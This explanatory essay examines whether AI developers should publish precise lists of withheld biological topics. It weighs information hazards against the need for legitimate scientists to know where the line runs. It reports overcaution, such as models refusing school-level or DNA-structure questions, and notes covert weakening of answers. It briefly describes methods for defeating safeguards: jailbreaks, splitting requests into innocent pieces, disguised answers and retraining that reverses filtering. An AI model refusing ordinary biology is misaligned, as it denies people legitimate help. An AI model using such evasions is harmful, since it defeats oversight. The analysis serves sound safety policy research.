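# Publishing a Precise Boundary of Hazardous Biological Knowledge: Information Hazard or Public Rule

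## What the boundary is and why publishing it is disputed

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from an enormous amount of text, including a great deal of biology. Nearly all of that biology is harmless, and students, doctors and laboratory scientists ask about it every day, but a small part could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers try to keep that part from users, so each developer has to decide where it begins. The hazard boundary is the line a developer draws between biological knowledge its model may give and knowledge it withholds. A withheld-topics list sets out that line in writing, topic by topic.

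Developers draw the line in very different places. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, put 398 risky biology requests to 52 models. The most permissive model refused 5.6% of them and the strictest refused 96.4%.

People who study these safeguards disagree about whether developers should publish the boundary in detail. Some fear that a precise list would show attackers which knowledge is most useful. Others argue that an unclear or hidden boundary blocks legitimate biology and keeps people from contesting the rule.

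### Where a developer needs a line

*Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers more than a dozen safeguards. Four of them (data filtering, unlearning, refusal training and classifier guards) require a developer to decide what counts as hazardous.

In data filtering, the developer runs a program over the documents before training and removes those that look hazardous, so that the model never learns their content. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained fairly small models on filtered text, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training them further on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of material that had been removed. The models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, but they could still use such information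 when the prompt contained it.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) adjusted a model so that hazardous text disrupted its internal activity, while ordinary text produced nearly the same activity as before. The Frontier Model Forum warns that modest effort, such as retraining the model on a small dataset, may reverse the effect.

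In refusal training, the developer trains the model on examples of good replies to requests, including refusals, or rewards the replies that human raters prefer. The hazardous knowledge stays in the model, and users can sometimes extract it with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat the training.

A classifier guard is a separate model that scores prompts and answers and blocks those it rates as hazardous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a guard trained on example texts that were generated from written rules for what is harmful. Adding explicit rules for what is harmless improved the guard significantly. Users can sometimes get past guards by splitting a dangerous request into innocent-looking steps, and guards can also block legitimate scientific questions.

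The developer makes the same decision at a different stage with each technique, about documents, stored knowledge, requests or answers. A company that uses all four techniques may not draw the boundary in the same place each time.

### Four levels of detail

A developer can state its boundary at four levels of detail: a general aim, broad categories, a topic list, or the operational form the software applies.

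When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, activated a stricter tier of safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said the safeguards were meant to stop the model from assisting with tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Few people would object to that aim, but it is too general for most people to use in deciding which biology papers to allow and which to withhold.

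Broad categories give only a rough idea of where the boundary lies. Anthropic's support page for its 2026 models Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 says that blocked areas include "a large fraction" of dual-use biology queries (those with both beneficial and harmful uses), and gives virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design as examples. A virologist can learn from the page that her field is affected, but not which of her questions will be blocked.

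A topic list is more detailed. Marshall and colleagues divide biology into three sets: a very narrow one that developers should remove from training data and refuse to nearly everyone, a set of dual-use research that verified scientists should be able to access, and a broad set that models should always answer questions about. Each set is divided into themes, and each theme into categories of particular mechanisms, methods or areas of knowledge. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly released guard model, has a similar hierarchy for all kinds of harmful content. It starts from 12 broad clusters and ends in subcategories, each with the surface cues that tend to mark it and links to harmless content that people might confuse with it.

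The operational form of the boundary consists of term lists, labelled examples and numerical cut-offs. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents that Li and colleagues had gathered for unlearning. Any training document containing at least two of those terms went to a classifier, which the team had trained on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier estimated the probability that each document was unsafe, and the pipeline deleted those that scored above a threshold. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable filter at Anthropic with a cut-off of 0.939. At that setting, the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing scores 25%, and its ordinary abilities did not drop significantly. A lower cut-off would move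 the boundary so that more documents were deleted.

The operational boundary can shift a good deal while the topic stays the same. O'Brien and colleagues used two filters with the same target. The first deleted every document that the term list caught, which removed 9.36% of the text in the last phase of training. The second had the classifier review those documents before deleting any, and removed 4.96%.

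Written rules don't settle every case either. Chen and colleagues gave a large language model their rules and asked it to flag violations. It did better than any other method they tried on artificial test documents, but when they added it as a second step in filtering real training data, the trained model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspected that real documents differ from the artificial ones, and that harm is too nuanced to specify by simple prompting, whereas a classifier can learn it from labelled examples. If they are right, someone with the complete written rules would still not know exactly which documents the filter removes. Similarly, the figure of 0.939 is public, but neither an attacker nor a biologist can use it without the classifier.

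### Information hazards

The worry about publication rests on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concept of an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False information can also do harm, but the definition excludes it.

Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes, and three of his forms matter for a hazard boundary. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without detailed data. His example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent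 idea or piece of data, even if it is already "known" and in print, because this shortens an adversary's search through the countless ways of doing harm.

These hazards vary with the level of detail. Labelled examples of hazardous text can be a data hazard. A topic list does not have to include such text, but an entry could still be an idea hazard if the reader had never thought of the topic. If journals and textbooks already cover the topic, the remaining hazard is mainly the attention hazard. The argument over topic lists therefore cannot be settled by pointing out that everything on them is already public.

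Researchers already work around information hazards. To measure dangerous knowledge without handing out a collection of it, Li and colleagues wrote questions about proxy knowledge, less dangerous material that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the hazardous kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers similarly measure how much an AI system helps with harmless procedures that resemble dangerous ones, and that such constraints leave a gap in the evidence about the size of the risk. Some researchers accept the hazard openly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that models can help people with little training match or exceed experts on some computer-based biology tasks, and its impact statement calls this finding a potential attention hazard. The researchers published it anyway because they thought concealing it would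 impede the development of governance, training and access controls.

### Precise or vague, public or secret

This debate often confuses how precise a boundary is with how public it is. Precision depends on how definitely the boundary sorts cases, while publicity depends on who can read it. Precise and vague boundaries can each be public or secret, and all four combinations occur in ordinary life.

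| | Public | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | A road sign sets a speed limit of 50 km/h. | A bank's software blocks card payments above a fixed sum from an unfamiliar country, and customers never see the figure. |
| Vague | A restaurant asks its guests to dress appropriately. | A club owner privately tells the doorman to turn away anyone who looks like trouble. |

The bank's rule shows that a secret boundary can be precise, and the BioTIER prompts are an example from biology. The prompts are fixed, and each passed three rounds of expert review, but Marshall and colleagues release their data only on request, to organisations with a record in AI safety research. They also withhold the name of one theme on which most of the 52 models answered every question. Anthropic's support page, by contrast, is public but too imprecise for anyone to predict from it how the safeguards will treat a given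 question.

How precise the boundary is and whether it is public are separate questions, and they bear on different complaints. If a guard blocks harmless biology, a developer can reduce the problem by making the rules more exact, without showing them to anybody. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier and later rewrote the classifier's rules to carve out benign uses in detail. This would spare users some wrongful blocks whether or not they could read the new rules. Greater precision alone does nothing for outsiders who complain that they have no say in where the line runs. The fear of helping attackers applies mostly to lines that are both precise and public.

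There are limits to how precise a line can honestly be. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) deny that any "bright lines" separate biological information useful only for harm from information that is safe to share, and describe a fuzzy region of intermediate hazard. Marshall and colleagues likewise call the present threshold a gradient. A developer can still choose an exact cut-off, as Chen and colleagues did, but informed people will disagree about which side of it some material belongs on.

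Keeping the rule secret is also different from hiding when it is applied. When Fable 5 blocked a biology question at its launch in June 2026, the user received a notice and the question went to a less powerful model. Fortune (2026) reported that its answers to certain requests about AI development were deliberately weakened without notice. The Frontier Model Forum lists covert weakening as an experimental option for biology too. A visible block shows users that they have reached the boundary, but not necessarily where it is. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), one researcher describes Claude Opus refusing a question about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomics of disease-causing viruses.

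### The case for each side

Opponents of publication argue that a list written by experts would show attackers which few topics worry those experts most. Li and colleagues applied this reasoning to their own benchmark, holding that not all areas of dual-use biology can be publicly listed and that a dataset of truly sensitive information would make malicious actors more capable. Lewis and colleagues point out that a sophisticated group probably knows the easy facts or will find them anyway, but that a large number of unskilled people may not rediscover even an easy insight without help. A precise public boundary would also let users word requests to fall just outside it. Withholding the list leaves a developer free to release it later, whereas publication cannot be undone.

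The case for publishing the boundary begins with legitimate biologists, who could plan around it and point out mistakes. For example, NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (July 2026) collected users' screenshots of school-level biology questions that the safeguards had flagged. Marshall and colleagues attribute both excessive and insufficient refusal to a lack of targeted safeguards, which they say are hard to build without a clear definition of "hazardous". They want developers to converge on a shared definition, because an attacker whom one model refuses can ask another. Outside researchers also need the details to check whether a safeguard works. EleutherAI, the group behind the filtering experiments, complains in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that developers who report filtering their data do not describe how. Lewis and colleagues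 warn that secrecy makes well-meaning scientists more likely to misuse something by accident and less able to prepare against deliberate misuse. Bostrom adds that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is worth pursuing.

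## What developers and researchers have published about their biological filters

University and non-profit researchers have published much more about their biological filters than the large AI companies have. The decision to publish was easier for the researchers because they mostly worked with proxy knowledge and small research models. The companies have described how some of their safeguards work, but have said very little about which biological knowledge those safeguards restrict.

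### A test designed for publication

When Li and colleagues built the WMDP benchmark in 2024, the leading AI companies used private questions to test their models for dangerous knowledge, and outsiders who wanted to improve safeguards had no common test of whether they worked. The team wanted a test it could safely publish, so it wrote questions about knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

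The team sorted biology into three levels of hazard. The lowest was general biology, which they thought a model should keep. The highest was instructions for a biological weapon, which they thought a model should not contain and did not want to write down themselves. In between was expert-level virology and similar knowledge that a weapon-maker would probably need. They drew all their biology questions from this middle level, and expected that removing it from a model would also remove much of the weapons knowledge.

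Some of the proxies are precursors to later work. For example, research that makes existing pathogens more transmissible or virulent comes before the development of new viruses, so a model without knowledge of that research will also lack much of the knowledge needed to develop new viruses. Other proxies are close to sensitive material. In chemistry, where a single topic can range from harmless to very sensitive, the team wrote questions near the edge of the sensitive part. For cyberweapons, they asked about components with mainly offensive uses.

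The first public version had 1,520 biology questions in six named categories. These include dual-use virology (240 questions), the history of bioweapons and bioterrorism, and enhanced potential pandemic pathogens (281 questions). The last is a US policy term for dangerous pathogens that researchers have made more transmissible or virulent. Li and colleagues did not think they could list every area openly, so they chose areas that would show what sort of information a model should not give out but were "unlikely to cause significant additional risk" once published.

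They defended that judgement about marginal information area by area. The historical material was already online. They thought a low-skilled person with an internet connection could easily find much of the practical laboratory knowledge. For one stage of weapons development, they added nothing beyond the historical material because they worried about disclosing sensitive information. They included one category of research with significant medical uses because they thought wide public access to it had little value and could do harm. A biologist in that field may well disagree, and can challenge the decision because both the category and the reasoning are published.

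The team then removed every remaining question that experts flagged as too sensitive, based on their own views of the risk. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question. The team also worked with outside lawyers to assess the benchmark against US export controls, which restrict some technical information as well as physical goods.

This process removed 122 biology questions, about 7% of the total, which the team kept private and used to test whether the proxies worked. Two open models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence for the proxy approach, at least for those two models and that unlearning method, but outsiders can't verify it without seeing the 122 questions.

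The papers behind the questions are harder to get than the questions. O'Brien and colleagues, who used Li and colleagues' collection of these papers a year later, report that people must register to download it. They add that Li and colleagues shared neither their keyword list nor any record of which question came from which paper. The papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so a reader who already has access to the literature would learn only which papers the experts had picked. That kind of information can create an attention hazard.

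### A published filter and an unpublished pile of documents

O'Brien and colleagues documented almost every step of the filter they built from this collection. To make the term list, they had a language model pick out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, then asked it whether each one, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in proxy papers rather than general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms.

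O'Brien and colleagues published the prompts, the 40% rule, the classifier's cut-off (0.0105), the filtering code, the finished language models and a random sample of 100 terms. They later presented the work at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, again with links to the code and models.

The printed sample reveals less than one might expect, because much of it is the everyday vocabulary of immunology and laboratory work. The terms help a computer recognise a certain type of paper, but they don't show what is dangerous about it. An attacker would probably learn less from this operational form of the boundary than from a short topic list written by experts, even though the operational form is more exact. A biologist would also learn less about what she may ask, but she can at least see from the sample how broad the filter is, which nobody can do with a hidden list.

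Publishing the filter partly undercut the registration step for the original papers. The term list summarizes that collection, so even a sample of it reveals a little about which papers were selected.

O'Brien and colleagues explain their openness in their blog post by saying that the proxy knowledge they filtered is "not unsafe in itself". They also avoided the hardest question, where to draw the line, by taking the existing WMDP test as their target. They acknowledge that a real product needs careful boundaries and that drawing them usually leaves grey areas that people can exploit. Their biological filter is one of the best documented, but they don't claim that its boundary would suit a product.

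The team did withhold the documents that its filter removed, "in an abundance of caution". It is unclear how much this achieves, because the source text and the code are public. Anyone without the full term list could try to rebuild it from the printed prompts and the registered papers. The entire filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics processors, and the keyword stage needs only ordinary processors. Withholding the documents makes an attacker do some work but doesn't put the material out of reach.

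That work would give an attacker little guidance about which topics are dangerous. The filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. According to the blog post, more than 400 million documents were searched, which suggests that over 30 million were removed. Most of these are probably harmless, since the keyword stage was deliberately set to remove too much rather than too little.

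Elsewhere in their paper, O'Brien and colleagues supply a stronger argument for holding it back. They argue that someone trying to restore the missing knowledge to a filtered model may lack good training text more than computing power. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on their questions and datasets, whereas the removed documents would be free training text on roughly the right subjects. The gain to an attacker would still be modest, since the registered papers are better suited to the purpose, and O'Brien and colleagues used them for their own attacks on the models.

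This reasoning wouldn't apply to every filter. The more accurate a filter is, the more its discarded documents resemble a hand-picked collection of hazardous text. A company with a precise filter for real weapons knowledge would have a much better reason to keep those documents private than O'Brien and colleagues had.

### What Anthropic printed and what it left out

O'Brien and colleagues set a useful standard for companies that say they filter their training data. Such a company should explain what it removed, how, how much, and how it judged the result. Anthropic's data-filtering study, which Chen and colleagues published in August 2025, meets about half of it. Chen and colleagues describe the detection methods they compared, report how well these worked, and give the chosen cut-off and its effect on the model's test scores. They don't print the rules that defined harmful chemical, biological,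 radiological and nuclear content or say what share of the training data the filter removed, and they give no reason for either omission.

Chen and colleagues also compiled a list of names associated with such weapons and scored documents by how densely those names appeared. They kept this list private too. Opponents of publication would probably worry about it more than anything else in the study. But adding the list to the main classifier brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the same documents.

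Anthropic calls the written rules behind its classifier guards a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* includes a full example for chemical weapons, with one table of harmful content and another of harmless content. The example uses Schedules 1 and 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which are public lists of controlled chemicals, to define which substances matter, so a reader can work out fairly well what the rules cover.

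A few months later Anthropic put guards of this type on Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they at first dealt only with biological weapons. So the rules the public can read cover chemistry, although the company first deployed rules about biology. The treaty schedules may explain part of the difference, because they gave the researchers a ready-made public list to cite. But official lists of dangerous pathogens and toxins also exist, so the schedules can't be the whole explanation.

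The same report does not describe the threat models Anthropic has prioritised, meaning its accounts of who might try to build a weapon and how an AI model could help. Anthropic says it left them out "to avoid inadvertently increasing the likelihood of attempted misuse". Li and colleagues had worried instead about making attackers more capable. A threat model could encourage someone to try without teaching them a technique, by showing that experts consider a particular route plausible.

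Anthropic gives a reason for leaving out the threat models but no separate reason for leaving out the biological constitution. It built the guards to block information relevant to those threat models, so a detailed set of rules would presumably reveal a good deal about them.

Anthropic did disclose the structure of the constitution, which sorts uses of the model into prohibited uses, uses that could be legitimate but bear on a threat model, and clearly permitted uses. A biologist can learn from this that a middle category exists, but not whether her own work falls in it.

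After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic also published its conclusion that most of the added risk comes from help with long, difficult processes that involve repeated exchanges with the model. The guards therefore aren't meant to stop someone from learning a single, commonly available fact. Anthropic admits that they often do, which shows that the boundary in operation was wider than the company intended.

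Some outsiders see more of the safeguards than the public does. Anthropic pays invited testers to look for ways around its safeguards, using test queries based on its threat model. It also exempts some vetted customers from certain blocks.

Anthropic has disclosed more about attacks on its classifiers than about the rules they enforce. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes two kinds of attack that the earlier classifiers were vulnerable to. In one, the attacker breaks a harmful request into pieces that look innocent. In the other, the attacker has the model disguise its answer. The paper also explains that the new classifiers respond by reading each answer together with the question that prompted it and by monitoring the model's internal activity. Anthropic gives one example of the rules, again from chemistry: Claude should help with college homework but not with making Schedule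 1 chemicals.

One possible reason companies publish attack methods but withhold their rules is that they can fix a weakness before describing it, whereas a list of the topics that worry their experts stays sensitive for as long as those worries are justified.

### Other companies and independent definitions

By August 2025, OpenAI, Google and Meta had also mentioned filtering harmful content from training data. OpenAI reported that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for gpt-oss, its family of downloadable models, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements and found that none gave precise details on any of their four points.

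In the system cards and model cards they publish with new models, companies often say more about a model's abilities than about the boundary its safeguards enforce. O'Brien and colleagues quote several from 2025. Google warned that later versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach a critical level of ability to help novices do harm within months. OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Such statements help outsiders understand why a company added safeguards, but a biologist can't use them to predict which of her questions the safeguards will block.

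O'Brien and colleagues think companies are silent about their filters because they hide the details of their training data to protect themselves from competitors and copyright lawsuits. This is plausible, since a company that describes the documents it removed also reveals something about those it collected. But it is the view of an organisation that favours open models, and the companies have not confirmed it.

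More detailed definitions have come from elsewhere. Marshall and colleagues try to mark the boundary from both sides. They define a narrow set of highest-risk topics and also include "close-to-boundary" questions, which ask for harmless, high-level or widely known information about a risky subject. A model should answer these. If it refuses, its developer has drawn the line too far into ordinary biology, and the developer can discover this without seeing any hazardous text.

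*HaloGuard 1.0* also comes with an example constitution, and this one has a section called the "harmless boundary". It permits users to discuss the history of chemical weapons and their treaties, for instance, or to ask about public health, epidemiology and biosafety. The developers released the guard itself, so anyone can download it and see how it treats a given passage in practice, even where the written rules are brief.

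Lists of permitted topics seem much easier to publish than lists of forbidden ones. They carry less risk, because knowing that a chatbot will explain epidemiology helps few attackers, and they tell most legitimate users what they want to know. But they still reveal where the developer thinks the danger begins, especially when the permitted examples are very close to the boundary.

### Models of DNA and protein

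Developers of AI models trained on biological sequences rather than ordinary text have been quite open about what data they left out. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners trained Evo 2, a model of DNA, without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus). The company EvolutionaryScale trained the open version of its protein model, ESM3, without viral sequences or sequences from the US government's public control list of select agents and toxins.

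These boundaries are both public and fairly precise. Developers of sequence models can state an exclusion in a few words because public databases already label sequences by the organism they came from. Publishing the exclusion also tells an attacker little, since everyone knows that viruses can be dangerous and an attacker can find the select agents list without a model's documentation. Companies that filter text don't have such labels, and a single paper may contain routine virology on one page and much more sensitive material on the next.

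People may be able to undo these exclusions. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that further training can reverse the effect of filtering at relatively low cost in the protein models studied. The researchers recognised that this finding might be an information hazard, and cited Bostrom's paper on the subject. They published it anyway because they thought it showed the need for other safeguards, such as controls on access to models or data, and would encourage people to develop sturdier ones.

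The researchers withheld the models, the removed data and the code for the further training. But the sequences all come from public sources, and the paper gives the information needed to reproduce the results, including the training settings and the similarity thresholds for separating the data. This approach is more cautious than that of O'Brien and colleagues, who released their models, but it has the same limitation. A reader with the skill to follow the method can rebuild what was withheld, and the paper's main finding is that the critical step requires few resources. Withholding these materials probably does more to stop people who can run someone else's code but couldn't write their own.

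### How the reasons compare

Nearly all the stated reasons for withholding biological material are about attackers. Export law comes up only with WMDP, where it was a check on publishing the benchmark but, as far as Li and colleagues report, did not determine which categories they could name. No company in these cases says it is protecting a trade secret. Several omissions, including Anthropic's filtering rules and the amount of data it removed, have no stated reason.

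This makes the companies' silence hard to interpret, because a company worried about attackers might publish exactly the same things as one worried about competitors. Safety is a weak explanation for leaving out the percentage of data removed, since it is hard to see how that number would help anyone build a weapon, and O'Brien and colleagues published theirs without apparent concern. Safety is a much better explanation for withholding a list of names or a ranking of threats.

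The table below groups the cases by the most detailed public description of each one's biological boundary. Some cases fit imperfectly. For instance, Chen and colleagues give an exact cut-off, but they appear under "general aim" because the cut-off is no use without the classifier.

| Most detailed public level | Case | What the public can and cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| General aim | OpenAI, Google and Meta, training-data filters as of August 2025 | The companies mention filtering, without precise details of targets, methods, amounts or results. |
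| General aim | Chen and colleagues, data filter | Methods, cut-off and test results are public. The rules, the list of names and the share of data removed are not. |
| General aim | Anthropic, guards for Claude Opus 4 | The focus on biological weapons and the three classes of use are public. The biological rules and the threat models are not. |
| Broad categories | Li and colleagues, WMDP | Six categories and the proxy questions are public. The 122 sensitive questions and the keyword list are not, and the collected papers require registration. |
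| Broad categories | Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 | The excluded groups of organisms and toxins are public. |
| Topic list | Marshall and colleagues, BioTIER | Sets, themes and categories are public, apart from the name of one theme. The test prompts are available only on request. |
| Operational form | O'Brien and colleagues, data filter | Prompts, code, cut-off, models and a sample of the terms are public. The removed documents are not. |
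| Operational form | *HaloGuard 1.0*, guard model | An example constitution and the guard itself are public. |
| Operational form | *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* | The method, thresholds and training settings are public. The models, the removed data and the code for further training are not. |

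## How naming a topic could help an attacker

The main objection to publishing a list of withheld topics is signposting, meaning that an attacker could learn from the list where to look, even if it contains no instructions. For signposting to do much harm, an attacker has to read the list, change their mind about what works, spend less time searching, choose a different project and become more likely to succeed. Whether each step happens depends on the attacker or the list.

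### From reading a list to carrying out an attack

The attacker first has to find and understand the list. A page of topics with a sentence on each would be easy to follow, unlike the keyword file that O'Brien and colleagues built. Few would-be attackers probably read AI model documentation, but journalists do, and a news story about the forbidden topics could reach many more people than the list itself.

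To help an attacker, the list must also change what the attacker believes. Developers may block a topic because it is dangerous, because they fear bad publicity, or because their classifier can't separate it from a neighbouring topic. If an attacker knows that many topics were listed for reasons other than danger, any one entry is weaker evidence of danger.

A narrow list saves an attacker more searching than a broad one. Suppose an attacker is choosing among 200 topics, only four of which would be useful. Taking them in random order, the attacker would have to examine about 40 on average to find a useful one. If a developer publishes a list of ten topics that includes all four, the average falls to about two, a reduction of about 95%. With a list of 100 topics that includes all four, it falls to about 20, a reduction of half. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the attacker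 can recognise a useful topic on reaching it, which many people could not do.

Saving time matters only if the attacker then chooses something more dangerous. Someone who has already settled on a plan, or who can get only certain materials, may read the list and carry on as before. A change of plan could even make an attack less likely to work, because experts tend to worry most about the topics with the worst possible outcomes, and these may be much harder than what the attacker would otherwise have tried.

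The list can cause harm only if all these steps happen, so any given reader is presumably very unlikely to do harm because of it. Opponents of publication can still object that anyone can read a public list and that the worst biological attacks could kill millions of people. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it has worse consequences than overestimating it.

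### Four kinds of help

A list could help an attacker by suggesting an option, confirming that experts take it seriously, cutting search time, or showing where the restriction ends.

Most simply, naming a topic could give an attacker the idea. In a post on biological information hazards, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish argue that biosecurity researchers probably far outnumber would-be bioterrorists and are often better educated or more creative, so they are likely to think of many more dangerous ideas than bioterrorists would. The three also worry about careless people who intend no harm but might explore an interesting idea in public or try it out without appreciating the risk.

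Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, try to put a number on the cost of revealing an idea early. They imagine an unknown weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and that will become widely known in ten years anyway. If it becomes widely known today, the world is exposed to it for 30 years instead of 20. The risk from that design rises by half, which adds 2.5% to the total risk. (They call this 2.5 percentage points, which is too high unless the original 5% is itself the probability of a catastrophe.)

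They describe the example as contrived, and it assumes that risk grows steadily with time. Still, it is a reasonable answer to the claim that someone will publish the idea sooner or later. Some ideas are slow to appear even when they seem obvious afterwards. Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that Darwin arrived at natural selection about 20 years before Wallace. But the calculation applies only to ideas that are new to attackers. Publishing a list of textbook topics would not bring anything forward by ten years, so the suggestion effect depends on what the list adds to public sources.

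Confirmation from a list can help an attacker who already knows about a topic but is unsure whether it is worth months of effort. The list gives them the opinion of specialists they could never consult. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to achieve it. A list entry is weaker evidence than a demonstration, because experts can worry about a weapon that nobody has ever made to work, but it may still be enough to prompt someone to start. Bakerlee and Alexanian cite a 1999 email in which an al-Qaeda leader wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons because its enemies kept expressing concern about them.

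Publicizing hazardous topics creates an attention hazard because it shortens an attacker's search, even when every topic is already in print. Bostrom adds that the better defenders become at focusing on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary. A developer who removes harmless topics from a list to avoid hindering legitimate biologists therefore also makes the list a better guide for attackers.

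Showing where the restriction ends is different because the attacker learns about the safeguard rather than about biology. Someone who already has a project in mind could use a precise list to find which parts of the project the model will still help with. Similarly, Bakerlee and Alexanian think it is safe to mention that some DNA suppliers fail to screen their orders properly, but that a list of those companies would be an information hazard.

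*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) argues that official lists of dangerous agents can reduce security, because regulators tighten the rules for listed agents while other dangerous ones are neglected. The article is about where defenders direct their attention, but an attacker could also use such a list to choose an agent that isn't on it.

### Repeating what is already public

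In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt argues that scientists should be wary even of citing hazards that are already public. He was responding to a controversy over a laboratory-made pox virus. People familiar with the field already knew that such work was possible. Most other people probably would not have realized this on their own, but news articles explained it to them.

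Esvelt wrote that anyone with an internet connection can find the genetic blueprints of viruses that might kill millions, and that certain online articles conveniently summarise worse hazards. He told readers that he had deliberately left out references for this. He argued that each additional citation, though it may seem nearly harmless, adds to a "tragedy of the commons" in which many small contributions together do serious damage.

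One AI developer's list of hazardous topics might reveal little, but a reader who compared five lists could see which topics every developer's experts had chosen. That overlap would be stronger confirmation than any single list that those topics are hazardous, although no developer would have decided to publish it.

Esvelt doesn't show that a citation has ever helped an attacker. He is also concerned with "truly dangerous technical details", which a topic list need not contain. He doesn't favour secrecy in every case. He published his own work on spreading genetic changes through wild populations after experts from several fields agreed it would be difficult to misuse. But for hazardous DNA sequences, he proposed a private database for checking orders, in which no contributing expert would know what the others had added.

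Lewis and colleagues' distinction between sophisticated and unskilled attackers applies here too. If only sophisticated groups are likely to attack, publishing an easily discovered fact can help defenders while adding little risk, but publishing it is riskier when the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled. For example, if a state weapons programme has a 95% chance of working something out for itself, publication can raise that chance by only five percentage points, whereas it could raise an amateur's 5% chance by as much as 95 points.

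Lewis and colleagues point out that attackers differ in their ability to use what they know. The same information can be hazardous if a rogue state has it and harmless if a would-be bioterrorist has it but lacks the money, equipment or skill to act on it. Those who would learn the most from a list are therefore often the least able to use it.

### Skill, materials and organisation

The most important reply to the signposting argument is that would-be attackers have trouble with the practical work, so telling them what to attempt changes little. They need hands-on skill, materials, a place to work and often accomplices they can trust to keep quiet. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) lists as a "myth" the idea that the growth of amateur biology could provide bioterrorists with knowledge, tools and equipment. It quotes an earlier article describing an imagined world where almost anyone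 of average intelligence could create new organisms in a garage.

People who worry about information hazards accept some of this. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle and argue that the pieces hardest to discover are the most hazardous to reveal. The hardest piece may be tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists pick up by doing the work and seldom write down. If so, a list of topics reveals one of the easier pieces. Esvelt considered the supply of made-to-order DNA a key bottleneck and thought that adequate screening of orders could eliminate the most serious foreseeable threats from attackers without state backing.

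The reply is less convincing over a longer period. Crawford and colleagues argue that applied skill matters less and knowledge matters more as DNA synthesis and laboratory automation improve. A developer can't take back a published list, so it has to consider what readers may be able to do in ten years as well as what they can do now.

The choice of topic also affects how hard the work is, because an attacker who learns of an easier route needs less skill to follow it. Lewis and colleagues say more generally that information can substitute for other resources, and is particularly hazardous when it substitutes for something the attacker lacks. A list might therefore reduce the skill an attacker needs if it pointed to neglected easy projects, but not if it pointed only to ambitious and difficult ones.

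### A laboratory trial with novices

The largest public experiment on the skill barrier is a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025 to work alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

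The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading AI models without their safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet alone. They told everyone the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

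On the trial's main outcome, four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and the estimate of the effect was imprecise. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. They calculate that, with so few finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

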